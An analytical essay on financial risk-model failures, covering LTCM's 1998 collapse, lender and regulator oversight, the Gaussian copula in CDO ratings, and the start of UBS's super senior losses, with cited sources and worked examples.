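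Convergence trades are particularly sensitive to such errors. If two equally volatile bonds have a correlation of 0.98, a position that is long one and short the other is a fifth as volatile as either bond alone. A small drop in the correlation, to 0.92, doubles the position's volatility to two-fifths of either bond's.

Jorion had only public information, and the safety margins the partners described to MacKenzie would have offset some of this. But those margins were still based on about five years of data. Tripling a correlation of 0.1 is cautious if the future resembles those five years, but may be far too little otherwise.

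MacKenzie thinks the main cause lay outside the fund. LTCM's success had led banks and other hedge funds to copy it, either by working out its trades or by finding the same opportunities independently. Together they held what he calls a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. When some of them sold, prices moved against the rest, who then sold too. This shared ownership would explain why trades with no economic connection, such as Royal Dutch shares and US swap spreads, began to lose money together.

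MacKenzie tested the idea that copycats were closing their positions against the simpler one that investors were just fleeing to safety. A flight to safety should widen swap spreads in every country, while copycats closing their positions should widen spreads most where LTCM had bet that they would narrow.

| Country | Spread in June–July 1998 | Spread in September 1998 | LTCM's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
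| United Kingdom | 0.52 points | 0.92 points | Narrower |
| United States | 0.41 points | 0.64 points | Narrower |
| Japan | 0.34 points | 0.41 points | Neutral overall |
| France | 0.17 points | 0.23 points | Wider |

The figures fit his account. He had data on nine of the thirteen major positions, and all nine fit it. Five of them are hard to explain by a flight to safety alone. The evidence calls for some caution because the prices came from JWM Partners, the fund Meriwether set up afterwards, and the former partners had an interest in blaming their imitators. However, Costas Kaplanis, who ran global arbitrage at Salomon, gave MacKenzie much the same account from outside the fund. A bigger problem is that in September other traders were also betting against LTCM. MacKenzie acknowledges that this would have moved the same prices in the same direction, so his data cannot separate the imitators'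 selling from the run on the fund.

LTCM may also have been too big for its markets even without imitators. It was one of only a few traders in some of the more obscure markets, although its arbitrage positions in US securities were small compared with similar exposures at commercial banks. The IMF (1999) cited estimates of $80 billion for LTCM and $3,000 billion for the banks. Dunbar, in *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge*, argues that the models assumed thousands of investors on the other side, and that LTCM's own size made this false. The partners came to a similar view. In their talks after the rescue, they estimated that halving the core positions would not have saved the fund, but that it might just have survived with a quarter of them.

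### Did VaR limits force the selling?

Some critics went further and blamed risk models for the crisis itself. According to this argument, the Russian default made markets more volatile, which raised every bank's VaR. Banks that reached their VaR limits had to sell, which made markets more volatile still and pushed other banks over their limits. Each bank would be acting prudently by its own model, but together they would cause the panic the models were supposed to protect them from.

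Jorion, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, replied that the facts did not support this. The argument assumes that banks held similar positions, but the daily trading results of six large US banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000. The capital rules based on VaR applied only to commercial banks, most of which held far more capital than they had to. The required capital also changed very slowly, because it was the higher of the previous day's VaR and at least three times the average VaR of the past sixty days. A bank's VaR would have had to more than triple overnight to have an immediate effect. Jorion calculated that for a fixed holding of US shares, the requirement peaked only at the end of November, when the crisis was over.

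This is a convincing defence of the capital rules, but banks also set internal VaR limits for their trading desks, and those can force a sale the same day. One trader told MacKenzie that the accountants who managed some investment banks would say "you've hit your risk limit. Close the position." Jorion's calculations do not cover such limits. His correlation of 0.12 is also an average over more than two years, and it could easily be that low even if everyone was selling the same things for a few weeks.

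Still, VaR limits were probably not essential to the selling in August 1998, because people had plenty of other reasons to sell. Kaplanis recalled managers at a British bank who closed its swap positions because they disliked the losses, and hedge funds that sold because they expected their investors to leave. Lenders' demands for collateral also led to sales.

### What the partners knew

Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, LTCM's two Nobel laureates, had helped create option pricing theory, and several other partners had taught finance. They also warned about the limits of models. Harvard Magazine's *Risk without Reward* (2001) reports that on the day the prize was announced in October 1997, Merton told his students it was a mistake to think you could "eliminate risk just because you can measure it". When investors asked what could go wrong, the partners named a sudden rush into safe securities,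 which is what happened.

LTCM supplemented its risk model by testing the portfolio against a stock-market crash, a devaluation in China and the failure of European monetary union. It also bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default. MacKenzie concludes that blind faith in models does not explain LTCM's crisis, since the traders had often built the models themselves and knew their weaknesses. Meriwether told him that experience of how bond markets worked was more important than mathematics.

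LTCM's former general counsel was harsher, saying in an interview published by Better Markets that the fund had used "fatally flawed" VaR models and too much leverage. The partners also admitted after the rescue that they had given VaR too much weight compared with stress tests. These admissions are compatible with MacKenzie's account, because the partners' stress tests mostly covered events such as defaults and devaluations, and did not cover the possibility that other people with the same trades would all have to sell.

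The partners had reason to think of it, because they knew that Salomon was selling and that others had copied them. Victor Haghani, a partner, said they had paid little attention to other leveraged traders because "we thought they would behave similarly to ourselves", meaning that they would hold on or buy more when prices fell. This judgment about people did not come from a model. It was wrong, partly because most rivals had bosses or investors who could order them to stop, whereas LTCM had locked in its investors' money for three years.

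Siconolfi and colleagues report that Scholes, Merton and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, also raised concerns inside the fund as LTCM became the biggest trader in some illiquid markets. "What if you had to get out?" Scholes asked at the weekly risk meetings. An LTCM spokesman denied that there were significant divisions over strategy. If the report is right, highly qualified people raised the right concern in time but did not get the positions cut.

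The partners came closest to deferring to their model in the early summer, when they sold the assets that were easy to sell and took the lower risk figure as a sign of progress. They did not need better training to see the problem, since anyone who has tried to sell an unusual asset in a hurry knows that it can take a long time. For the most part, they had grounds for confidence that were independent of the model: a four-year record, long experience of bond markets and deliberate safety margins. But these grounds were based almost entirely on years when other traders had been willing to buy what LTCM wanted to sell.

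## Why did banks and investors trust Long-Term Capital Management with so little information?

Unlike LTCM's partners, the banks and brokers that financed the fund could not see its whole portfolio, but they still gave it easier terms than they gave smaller funds. They wanted its business, and most of them held collateral, which seemed to make it unnecessary to know much about the borrower.

### What lenders asked for and what they got

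Before dealing with a hedge fund, a bank normally reads its partnership agreement, looks at its past returns, and asks about its leverage, how quickly it could sell its positions and how soon its investors could withdraw. The bank then limits how much the fund may owe it and monitors the fund. LTCM's lenders did some of this. *Banks' Interactions with Highly Leveraged Institutions* (Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, 1999), the fullest official account of how they behaved, describes large funds that sent their banks a profit figure every month, an unaudited balance sheet every quarter and an audited one every year. These funds usually gave figures for derivatives only once a year, as broad totals. Banks filled the gaps with meetings and phone calls, so what they learned depended largely on what the fund's managers chose to tell them.

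*Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* (Edwards, 1999) notes that most hedge fund investors demanded and got extensive information about strategies and holdings, but that managers in great demand, such as LTCM's, could get away with reporting only their returns.

The accounts did contain some warnings. LTCM's statement for the end of 1997 showed leverage of about 28-to-1 and more than $1 trillion of derivatives, measured by the face value of the contracts. About 80 percent of the positions on the balance sheet were in the government bonds of seven rich countries, which sounds very safe. But a reader could not have worked out from the accounts that most of the fund's trades would lose money together if investors rushed to the assets that were easiest to sell.

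Each bank knew its own trades with LTCM, but the fund had about 75 counterparties in repo and about 50 in derivatives, and the way it closed positions made any single trade hard to interpret. The financial journalist Shirreff reports in *Lessons from the Collapse of Hedge Fund, Long-Term Capital Management* that when LTCM wanted to get out of a swap, it often took on an opposite swap with another bank instead of cancelling the first. If Bank A had a $1 billion swap with LTCM, its records would not show whether the fund had offset that risk with an equal and opposite swap at Bank B or doubled it with an equal swap in the same direction.

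LTCM stayed secretive almost to the end. Two Merrill Lynch executives visited on September 9, 1998, while the partners were seeking new capital, but by Merrill's account the executives saw no trading positions, books or documents. On September 20, New York Fed officials went through the portfolio with bankers from Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. According to Shirreff, everyone there was surprised, because the main counterparties had followed their own trades with LTCM closely but had no idea how large its trades were in total.

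### The loss that collateral did not cover

A bank's current exposure to a fund is the cost of replacing its contracts with the fund if the fund defaulted today. Its potential future exposure is how much more the replacement might cost by the time the bank has arranged it. LTCM's counterparties generally held collateral against their current exposure but not their potential future exposure.

Suppose a swap with a hedge fund is worth $10 million to a bank. The fund has delivered $10 million of Treasury bonds as collateral, so the bank records a net exposure of zero. The next day the fund defaults. The bank needs a week to find someone else to take the other side of the swap, and by then a replacement costs $18 million. The bank sells the bonds for $10 million and loses $8 million.

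Banks can protect themselves by requiring initial margin, which is extra collateral posted at the start of a trade. An initial margin of $8 million would have covered the bank's entire loss in the example, but LTCM generally did not have to post any. The example also leaves out the other banks. If fifty of them tried to replace similar swaps in the same week, each would push up the price for the rest. LTCM estimated that a default could cost its 17 largest counterparties a total of $3 billion to $5 billion.

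Banks did have models of potential future exposure, but these often estimated the most a fund might owe over the whole life of a swap, which could be five years or more. Many bankers reasonably thought the results were much too high, since a bank that collects collateral every day mainly needs to know what could happen in the week or two after a default. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision found that managers tended to leave such estimates out of their decisions or use them only loosely. Bankers thus showed little deference to these models, but most concentrated almost entirely on current exposure instead of getting better estimates.

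Banks also gave up some of their ability to close trades early. Their contracts with hedge funds usually let them do so if the fund lost about 20 percent of its value, but some of the largest funds had negotiated limits as high as 40 or 50 percent. LTCM started 1998 with $4.8 billion. Measured from January, it would have reached a 20 percent limit in August, at $3.84 billion, and a 50 percent limit at $2.4 billion. It ended August with $2.3 billion. Some contracts used annual or twelve-month average returns, which could further delay a bank's right to close its trades.

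### A fund as safe as the stock market

Before the crisis, LTCM maintained that its positions were about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500 and had almost no correlation with share prices. The arithmetic behind the risk claim is reasonable, even with leverage of more than 25-to-1. If a pair of offsetting bond positions typically gains or loses 0.6 percent in a year, a fund holding 25 times its capital in such positions will typically gain or lose 15 percent. Edwards puts the yearly standard deviation of the S&P 500 at 13.2 percent between 1989 and August 1998. LTCM's own figure before the crisis was about 11 percent, so a lender who checked the claim against the fund's past returns would have found it true, with the fund slightly less volatile than the index. The comparison was still a poor guide for a lender, because someone who buys shares without borrowing never faces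 a demand for more collateral.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought that LTCM's creditors might have accepted the claim or had models that gave similar results, but it did not establish which. A lender that didn't know the fund's positions could not have modelled the whole portfolio. It could only have used LTCM's reported returns, or recent prices for the kinds of trades it believed LTCM was making. Both came from the same calm years as the partners' estimates, so a lender's model that agreed with those estimates would have added little evidence.

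### Union Bank of Switzerland's option

The best-documented decision by senior bankers is Union Bank of Switzerland's 1997 deal with LTCM. The bank, one of the two that merged to form today's UBS, wanted a stake in the fund, which was popular enough to set conditions. Shirreff's *Another fine mess at UBS* describes the terms. For $300 million, the bank sold LTCM the right to buy $800 million of shares in LTCM's own fund at a fixed price seven years later. The bank bought those shares so that it could deliver them, and it was also allowed to invest $266 million directly.

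If the fund did well, LTCM would buy the shares at the old price and keep the gain. If the fund did badly, LTCM would not use its option, and the bank would be left with the shares. The $300 million fee was worth about as much as interest on an $800 million loan at half a percentage point above the rate banks charged each other. The bank was therefore taking a shareholder's losses for roughly a lender's return, plus whatever it made on the $266 million. If the fund collapsed, it could lose

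800 + 266 − 300 = 766

million dollars.

The seller of such an option normally limits its losses by selling some of the shares as their price falls. Merton and Scholes's option pricing theory assumes that the seller can keep doing this. Union Bank could not, because LTCM reported the value of its shares only once a month, nobody made a market in them, and the bank had to turn any shares it sold into a loan to LTCM that ran until 2004. Shirreff writes that the bank's risk managers apparently did not recognize the danger until around April 1998. Credit Suisse Financial Products had no better information about LTCM when it made a similar deal for $100 million, but it treated that amount as the most it was prepared to lose.

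The Independent's *Knives out in UBS boardroom shake-up* reported that four tiers of management, including the global head of risk, had to approve the transaction, and that the board approved it at least three times, most recently in May 1998. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources at a time when people from the two merged banks were blaming each other, so the details may be slanted. UBS's vice-chairman, Alex Krauer, said publicly that the size of the loss had struck the board like lightning, according to CBS News' *Bankers Resign Over Fund Debacle*. Marcel Ospel, the chief executive, said the bank had spread its exposure across several accounts and had lacked "an overall view" of the risk. These accounts could both be true, since a board can approve every part of a deal without anyone calculating the total possible loss.

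UBS wrote off 950 million Swiss francs, or about $680 million. In October 1998 the chairman, Mathis Cabiallavetta, resigned along with the chief risk officer, Felix Fischer, and two senior executives of the investment bank. An internal review found no gross negligence. Three of the four had come from Union Bank, according to American Banker's *UBS Chairman, 3 Top Execs Quit in Hedge Fund Fallout*.

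### Reputation, collateral and competition

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, concluded that LTCM grew so large primarily because its lenders failed to enforce their own standards. In GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), regulators describe a "halo" effect, in which lenders relied on the partners' credentials instead of ordinary credit analysis. They also say that competition for hedge fund business and several good years for the economy had made lenders less careful. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that lenders and investors tolerated LTCM's secrecy because of the partners' stature, the fund's record and the money to be made from dealing with it.

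Reputation clearly mattered. Banks' internal ratings gave funds credit for their size, past returns and the reputation of their managers. Funds with lower credit ratings might have to post initial margin, and smaller and newer funds tended to give banks better information than the large, established ones. Shirreff cites press reports that the heads of PaineWebber and Citigroup had each invested $10 million of their own money in LTCM, as had two of the top people at Bear Stearns, LTCM's clearing broker. These investments are good evidence that the executives believed in the fund, but Shirreff suggests that such ties may have made it harder for credit officers to ask tough questions.

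Competition explains the banks' leniency better than LTCM's reputation does. A bank that insisted on initial margin or a full list of positions could expect to lose the business to a rival. Dealing with LTCM also offered a chance to learn what it was trading. Reputation can explain only part of the leniency. LTCM officials told GAO that some firms had refused to deal with the fund because they did not expect to learn enough about its strategies. Those firms also knew about the Nobel laureates, and banks bargained over collateral with less prestigious, lower-rated funds too.

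Lenders' behaviour after the crisis supports this view. Surveys by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen found that banks asked for more data and more margin, and that hedge funds disclosed more. The funds could evidently have done so earlier if enough lenders had insisted, although after 1998 the funds were in a weaker position to refuse.

Collateral made these concessions look harmless, at least in swaps and repo. A credit officer could let a famous client skip the initial margin and still submit a report showing almost no exposure. Union Bank had no collateral protecting it on its option, so its decision must have rested on the fund's reputation and the bank's eagerness to invest.

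### What the regulators relied on

Regulators left banks to supervise hedge funds. Days before federal officials visited LTCM's offices, Alan Greenspan told a House committee that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money". The Federal Reserve had surveyed several large banks about hedge funds in late 1997 and early 1998. LTCM came up as one of the large funds, but the banks' procedures seemed adequate, and examiners did not independently check whether the banks followed them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission received LTCM's 1997 accounts in March 1998. It received more than a thousand other funds' statements that year, and it found no violation of its rules in LTCM's.

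Bank examiners concentrated on each bank's largest exposures after subtracting collateral, and LTCM was not among them. This was defensible for any one bank, since estimates of the possible losses went as high as $500 million for a single firm, while the eight American firms in the rescue each had between $4.7 billion and $42.7 billion of capital. The danger was that they would all close their trades at once, and the net figures did not reflect this risk. GAO doubted that the agencies would have seen the problem even if they had shared all their information, partly because they were all looking at exposures after collateral.

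Marge Roukema, who chaired a House subcommittee on financial institutions, questioned whether new guidance would help, since banks had not followed existing guidance (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, *The President's Working Group Study on Hedge Funds*, 1999). By January 2000, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2000) thought banks had improved but worried that the improvement might not last.

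Even with better checks, a bank would not have known what LTCM owed everyone else. One proposed remedy was an international credit register, which would add up banks' exposures to each large fund and let lenders see the total. The Financial Stability Forum's *Report of the Working Group on Highly Leveraged Institutions* (2000), written for a group of national and international financial authorities, considered a register but did not recommend it.

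## How did the Gaussian copula make mortgage securities look safe?

LTCM's lenders relied on collateral and the partners' reputation, while most investors in mortgage CDOs relied on a credit rating. The Gaussian copula, the best-known formula for estimating how likely the securities in a pool are to default together, helped rating agencies turn risky mortgage securities into AAA ones. Its inputs did more damage than the formula itself, and one of the biggest agencies adopted it surprisingly late, although journalists later blamed it for the crisis.

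### Why a tranche depends on correlation

In a pool of a hundred $1 million loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default and no recovery after default, the average loss is $5 million whether or not the loans tend to default together. But higher correlation moves risk from the bottom tranche of a CDO to the top. If defaults are independent, the loss will rarely exceed $10 million. The bottom tranche is nearly certain to lose something, and a top tranche that loses money only after the first $30 million is almost perfectly safe. If the loans all default together or not at all, there is a 5 percent chance that every tranche loses everything, so the top tranche is as risky as a single loan.

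### Li's formula

Insurers that sold annuities to married couples had a similar problem. They usually priced the annuities as if spouses died independently, although one death can hasten the other. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes how Jed Frees, Jacques Carriere and Emiliano Valdez allowed for this "broken heart" effect with a copula, a function that joins separate probabilities into one joint distribution. Using the copula lowered the value of the annuities by about 5 percent. David Li, a statistician with actuarial training, had taught alongside Carriere, and he saw that he could treat a company's default like a person's death.

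Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, gave a formula for the chance that two borrowers both default within a year:

Pr(both default) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(q₁), Φ⁻¹(q₂), γ)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two borrowers' individual chances of default. In effect, each borrower draws a score from a standard bell curve and defaults if the score is too low. Φ⁻¹(q) is the cut-off, the score below which a share q of draws fall. For a 5 percent chance of default, it is −1.645. Φ₂ is the chance that both scores fall below their cut-offs when the correlation between the scores is γ. If each borrower has a 5 percent chance of default, the chance that both default is 0.25 percent (5 percent of 5 percent) when γ is zero and about 0.7 percent when γ is 0.3.

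Li's examples were companies, not mortgages. He derived each company's default probability from market data such as bond prices, and he took the correlations from CreditMetrics, a risk system JPMorgan had introduced in 1997. He also showed that CreditMetrics already used the same formula, though not under the name "copula". The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek had worked out the underlying model about a decade earlier, for a firm that hoped to help banks swap loans. Li mainly added a way to model when each borrower would default, instead of only whether it would do so within a fixed period.

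Li acknowledged that separate default probabilities do not determine how likely defaults are to happen together. Many copulas fit the same probabilities, and his paper described several. MacKenzie and Spears think the Gaussian copula became popular because it was familiar, easy to program and already part of CreditMetrics.

### The one-factor model

A pool of a hundred loans contains 4,950 pairs, and each pair could have its own correlation. Vasicek's simplest version replaces them all with a single number, ρ. The score of borrower i is

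Xᵢ = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Zᵢ

M is a factor that affects every borrower, usually interpreted as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. The two are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. With this weighting, any two borrowers' scores have a correlation of ρ. A borrower defaults if Xᵢ is below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the default probability.

Once M is known, only luck separates the borrowers, and in a large pool luck averages out. The share of loans that default is then

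Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M)/√(1−ρ))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Suppose p is 5 percent and ρ is 0.3. In an average economy, with M at zero, 2.5 percent of the loans default. In a severe recession, with M at −2, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.548 × 2)/0.837, or about −0.66, and 26 percent default. The share reaches 30 percent when M is −2.2. M has a 1.4 percent chance of being lower than that, so there is a 1.4 percent chance that losses pass 30 percent.

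The next table shows the same calculation for other values of ρ, still with a default probability of 5 percent and no recovery. The average loss is 5 percent in every row.

| ρ | Chance that a second loan defaults if a first one does | Chance that losses stay below 3% | Chance that losses pass 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 20% | 1 in 5 million |
| 0.3 | 14% | 55% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 72% | 4.5% |

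Moody's would have rated a tranche with a 1-in-900 chance of loss about two steps below AAA, and one with a 1-in-30,000 chance clearly AAA, according to *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010), a former Moody's managing director's testimony to the US inquiry. By that standard, a tranche that starts to lose money at 30 percent easily earns an AAA rating if the correlation ρ is 0.05 but falls short if it is 0.3, and the formula does not show which value is right.

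### Two uses that popular accounts merge

Investment banks' derivatives departments used the Gaussian copula to price and hedge CDOs based on corporate debt. They had to recalculate their hedges often, sometimes daily, and at one bank the simulations took more than forty hours, so their quants put most of their effort into developing faster versions of the model. From about 2004, the departments usually inferred the correlation, ρ, by finding the value that made the model's prices match market prices.

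Rating agencies used the Gaussian copula to grade CDOs, including those made from mortgage securities. Standard & Poor's reported in 2001 that its program, CDO Evaluator, could run 100,000 scenarios on a PC in about two and a half minutes. That was fast enough because the agency had to rate each CDO only once. The agencies estimated default probabilities from historical records and relied largely on judgment for the correlations.

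Executives got the AAA rating from the rating agencies, and the banks' derivatives quants had little to do with it. MacKenzie and Spears found that mortgage CDOs were often built outside the derivatives departments, by groups such as those that specialized in mortgage securities. Some CDO firms did no correlation analysis of their own, because anyone could download the agencies' software and check that a planned CDO would get the ratings it needed. In 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used. He got a blank stare, because the firm had not used one.

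An executive who saw "AAA" in a report could not tell what correlation the rating was based on, although Moody's published its method and, from June 2005, its correlations.

### How the agencies rated mortgage CDOs

Until June 2005, Moody's modeled these CDOs without the Gaussian copula, replacing the real pool with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently. Witt gave the example of $100 million of BBB corporate bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and a top tranche of $70 million. If the analyst represents the pool as ten independent bonds, the top tranche loses money only if more than three default, and the chance of that is about 1 in 900. With twenty bonds, more than six have to default, and the chance is 1 in 30,000.

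The rating therefore depended heavily on the number of imaginary bonds, which Moody's called the diversity score. For mortgage securities, the score came from estimated correlations. Hardly any of these securities had defaulted, so Moody's had little data and asked its analysts how closely related they thought the different types were. Witt described the correlations as educated guesses and told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Moody's "made them up". Standard & Poor's had used a simple Gaussian copula since 2001, with a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same kind, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry.

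Meanwhile, the pools were becoming less diverse. Around 2000, home mortgages made up about a third of a typical CDO of this type, and the rest ranged from commercial mortgages to credit cards and aircraft leases. Then aircraft leases, mobile-home loans and mutual fund fees did badly. Many in the industry concluded that CDO managers had invested in too many businesses they didn't understand, and the managers concentrated on home mortgages. Moody's average diversity score for CDOs made from lower-rated securities fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004.

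Witt thought a model based on independent defaults no longer suited such pools. He was also wary of the Gaussian copula, because statisticians knew it made extreme outcomes too rare. He spent nights and weekends developing an alternative, but Moody's chose the copula. This probably made its ratings a little stricter, because when Witt compared the copula with the old model under the same correlation assumptions, the old model gave much lower expected losses at the AAA level.

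The new correlations were still far too low. Moody's set the correlation at 0.27 between two subprime securities issued a year apart, and at only 0.04 between a subprime and a prime mortgage security, barely above the 0.03 between subprime mortgages and credit cards. A fall in house prices would hurt both subprime and prime borrowers, but the estimates came from years when prices had been rising and few borrowers had fallen behind. Witt maintained that the data available in 2005 would not have justified much higher figures. Moody's later adopted correlations two to three times as high.

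The default probabilities were no better founded. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) reports that the agencies had separate groups for mortgage securities and for CDOs. The CDO group converted the mortgage group's rating of each security into a default probability without looking at the mortgages. Witt got permission to check the underlying securities in a few CDOs, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed.

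### Pooling what was already pooled

Pooling loans protects a lender because one borrower's bad luck has little effect on the total. In a security backed by thousands of mortgages, individual luck has already averaged out. The remaining risk is mostly exposure to M, which for home loans largely means the housing market, and pooling such securities together cannot remove it.

The one-factor model can show how much this matters. Suppose a hundred large mortgage pools all depend on the same M. Each loan has a 5 percent chance of default, and ρ is only 0.05. In each pool, a thin tranche absorbs losses between 9.5 and 11 percent. Losses have a 5 percent chance of reaching 9.5 percent, so each tranche is about as likely to suffer a loss as a BBB bond in Witt's example.

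A bank now puts the hundred thin tranches into a CDO, whose top tranche loses money only after losses reach 30 percent of the CDO. The thin tranches all begin to lose money at the same value of M, so they succeed or fail almost together, even though the mortgages behind them have a correlation of only 0.05. M has to fall only slightly further before the top tranche loses money too. The chance of that is 3.9 percent, whereas it would be practically zero if the thin tranches were independent. The chance that the whole CDO is wiped out is 2.2 percent.

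Real pools did not all depend on exactly the same factor, because house prices in California and Ohio can move differently. The rating agencies counted on such differences to limit losses. But when prices fell nationwide, subprime borrowers defaulted in large numbers in many regions at once.

### What the banks' modellers thought

Most of the people who knew the Gaussian copula best disliked it. MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews with modellers, traders, brokers, regulators and others in this market, 29 of them conducted before the summer of 2007. Two of the four modellers who criticized the copula before the crisis had made important technical contributions to it.

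All five modellers who gave an opinion before the crisis, even the one who came closest to defending the copula, complained that it did not fit market prices properly. If the model were right, a single value of ρ would reproduce the prices of every tranche of a CDO. Traders always needed a higher value for the safest tranche than for the middle ones, so they adjusted ρ for each. Three of the five also objected that the model did not meet the standard of option pricing theory, in which a contract's price is the cost of hedging it. One quant refused to call it a model and preferred "an elaborate interpolation". The copula's prices held mainly because everyone used the same model with similar inputs.

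Until about 2005, modellers had no good alternative to the Gaussian copula. Better models appeared after that, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched, and it was a fairly small participant in the market. One reason was that traders at different firms used the copula to communicate. Two traders close to agreeing on a complicated deal at five in the afternoon could settle on a correlation of, say, 12 percent and work out the price from it the next morning, even if the market had moved overnight. They could do this only if both used much the same model.

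Traders also had a financial reason to use the standard model. A CDO contract might run for ten years, and using the model helped them get the bank to count all of the expected profit immediately, which raised that year's bonus.

Hedging also gave traders a reason to keep using the copula. A bank's risk controllers used the standard model to judge whether a position was hedged, so a trader who hedged with a better model could look reckless. He might also lose money for years, because prices would keep following the model everyone else used. JPMorgan's quants had devised the market's standard version, but the bank didn't use it for its own valuations until a year later. It switched because the rest of the market had adopted it.

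### The correlation crisis of 2005

On May 5, 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the credit ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. Many hedge funds had made a trade that depended on the companies in standard credit indexes failing together or not at all. The funds had sold insurance against losses on the bottom tranches of these indexes and bought insurance on the middle tranches from banks. They chose the amounts so that a general rise or fall in companies' creditworthiness would have little effect. They earned more from insuring the bottom tranches than they paid for insurance on the middle ones.

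As the worked example shows, high correlation makes the bottom tranche safer. Trouble at two carmakers in a healthy economy suggested low correlation, meaning that companies might fail one at a time. According to people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed, one large fund began to get out by buying back the insurance it had sold. That raised the cost for the other funds, which tried to get out too. Insurance on the middle tranches became cheaper at the same time, so the funds lost money on both positions. On some days, no value of ρ could make the standard model match market prices.

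A banker told the Financial Times that month that people had thought the models were "almost infallible". One of MacKenzie's 2007 interviewees disagreed, saying that "no-one is that stupid" and that traders knew the hedge worked only if nothing else changed. Both were speaking after the losses, but the second account is more plausible, because these funds were deliberately betting on correlation and must have known it could change. They seem to have thought less about what would happen if everyone who had made the same bet tried to close it at once, which had also been LTCM's mistake.

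The episode showed that correlation could move sharply in an otherwise calm economy, and that a position could look hedged in the model and still lose a lot of money. It led to no major change in how banks modelled CDOs, and Moody's adopted the Gaussian copula for mortgage CDOs the following month. The episode was also poor preparation for the mortgage crisis, because it involved corporate debt and a fall in correlation, while the danger for AAA mortgage tranches was a rise.

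### Did one formula cause the crisis?

Salmon (2009) argued in *Recipe for Disaster*, a Wired cover story, that Li's formula had "devastated the global economy". In his account, the quants understood its weaknesses, but their managers made the big investment decisions and "lacked the math skills to understand what the models were doing". He thought the formula was dangerous because the managers could still understand a single correlation number. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Salmon that banks regularly asked him to explain the copula, and that he warned them every time not to use it for valuation or risk management.

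The article wrongly says that Li's method inferred correlation from the prices of credit default swaps, and that the correlations were low because those prices had a short history. Li's paper used market prices to estimate each company's own chance of default, and took the correlations from CreditMetrics. The rating agencies did not use swap prices for mortgage CDOs either.

MacKenzie and Spears also reject Salmon's account of people blindly trusting a formula. They found no such "model dopes" among their interviewees, and they blame the crisis on well-informed people who knowingly exploited the rating agencies' models. Two interviewees described using optimization programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche. Since the market generally pays higher yields on riskier securities, such a program tends to pick the ones whose risk the agency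 has underestimated most.

This evidence is stronger than Salmon's, but it concerns the people who built, traded and rated CDOs. The executives above them may still have believed the ratings. Salmon may be right that these executives could not follow the mathematics, though he names no examples. But a director who had never heard of a copula could have asked why the model treated prime and subprime mortgages as almost unrelated.

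The pattern of losses is evidence against blaming the formula itself. Banks' derivatives desks used the most sophisticated versions, and a bad loss there was about $1 billion, which a global bank can survive, whereas Citigroup alone lost $34 billion on mortgage CDOs. Financial institutions had written down over half a trillion dollars by early 2009, and NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* attributes more than $200 billion of that to such CDOs. Moody's had been giving mortgage CDOs AAA ratings for years with a model that assumed independent defaults, so the business could evidently have grown without Li's formula.

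The default probability also mattered more than the correlation. In the worked example, doubling ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the chance of losses above 30 percent from 1.4 to 4.5 percent. Leaving ρ at 0.3 and raising the default probability from 5 to 20 percent raises that chance to 23 percent. Analysts expected a BBB company to have roughly a 2 percent chance of defaulting over five years, and the usual assumption for corporate debt was a recovery rate of 40 percent. With those inputs and ρ still at 0.3, the chance of losses above 30 percent falls to about 1 in 11,000, which would put the tranche close to an AAA rating.

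The formula still deserves some of the blame. For a given ρ, it gives a lower probability than some other copulas do that many borrowers will default at once, and AAA tranches lose money only when that happens. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) names as a main cause the agencies' overreliance on statistical models that ignored how a weak economy makes borrowers default together. But the one-factor model has a term for that effect, and the agencies could have given it more weight. Kai Gilkes, who had worked at rating agencies for ten years, told Salmon that the agencies had not allowed for falling house prices because, if they had, "they would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO."

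The ratings also helped make the default estimates behind them wrong. Investors such as bond insurers used to examine the mortgages before they took on the riskier tranches. CDO managers paid more and cared mainly about getting the ratings they needed. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, these managers eventually bought "virtually all" of the BBB tranches, and the bond insurers withdrew. Lenders could then sell loans that the insurers might have refused, while the rating agencies kept estimating defaults from the record of earlier, better loans.

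## Why did UBS's largest exposure not appear in its risk reports?

UBS lost more on the super senior tranches of mortgage CDOs than on anything else. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission put the bank's holdings of these tranches at about $50 billion just before the crisis and its write-downs on them at $21.7 billion, roughly half of its $42.8 billion in total write-downs. The rest came from other securities backed by mortgages and consumer debt, some held in Dillon Read Capital Management (DRCM), its in-house hedge fund, and some at the desk that managed the group's spare cash. At each stage between the trading desk and the board, someone had a plausible reason to leave the super senior tranches out of the figures they passed on.

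### Why the desk kept the tranches

UBS's CDO desk bought mortgage securities, held them in a "warehouse" until it had enough for a CDO, and then sold the CDO's tranches to investors. Few investors wanted the super senior tranche, because it paid very little interest, so the desk kept it. Toward the end of the boom, the whole business depended on banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup keeping these tranches. UBS's fixed-income managers regarded this as a normal part of making CDOs, not as a sign that the market was running short of buyers.

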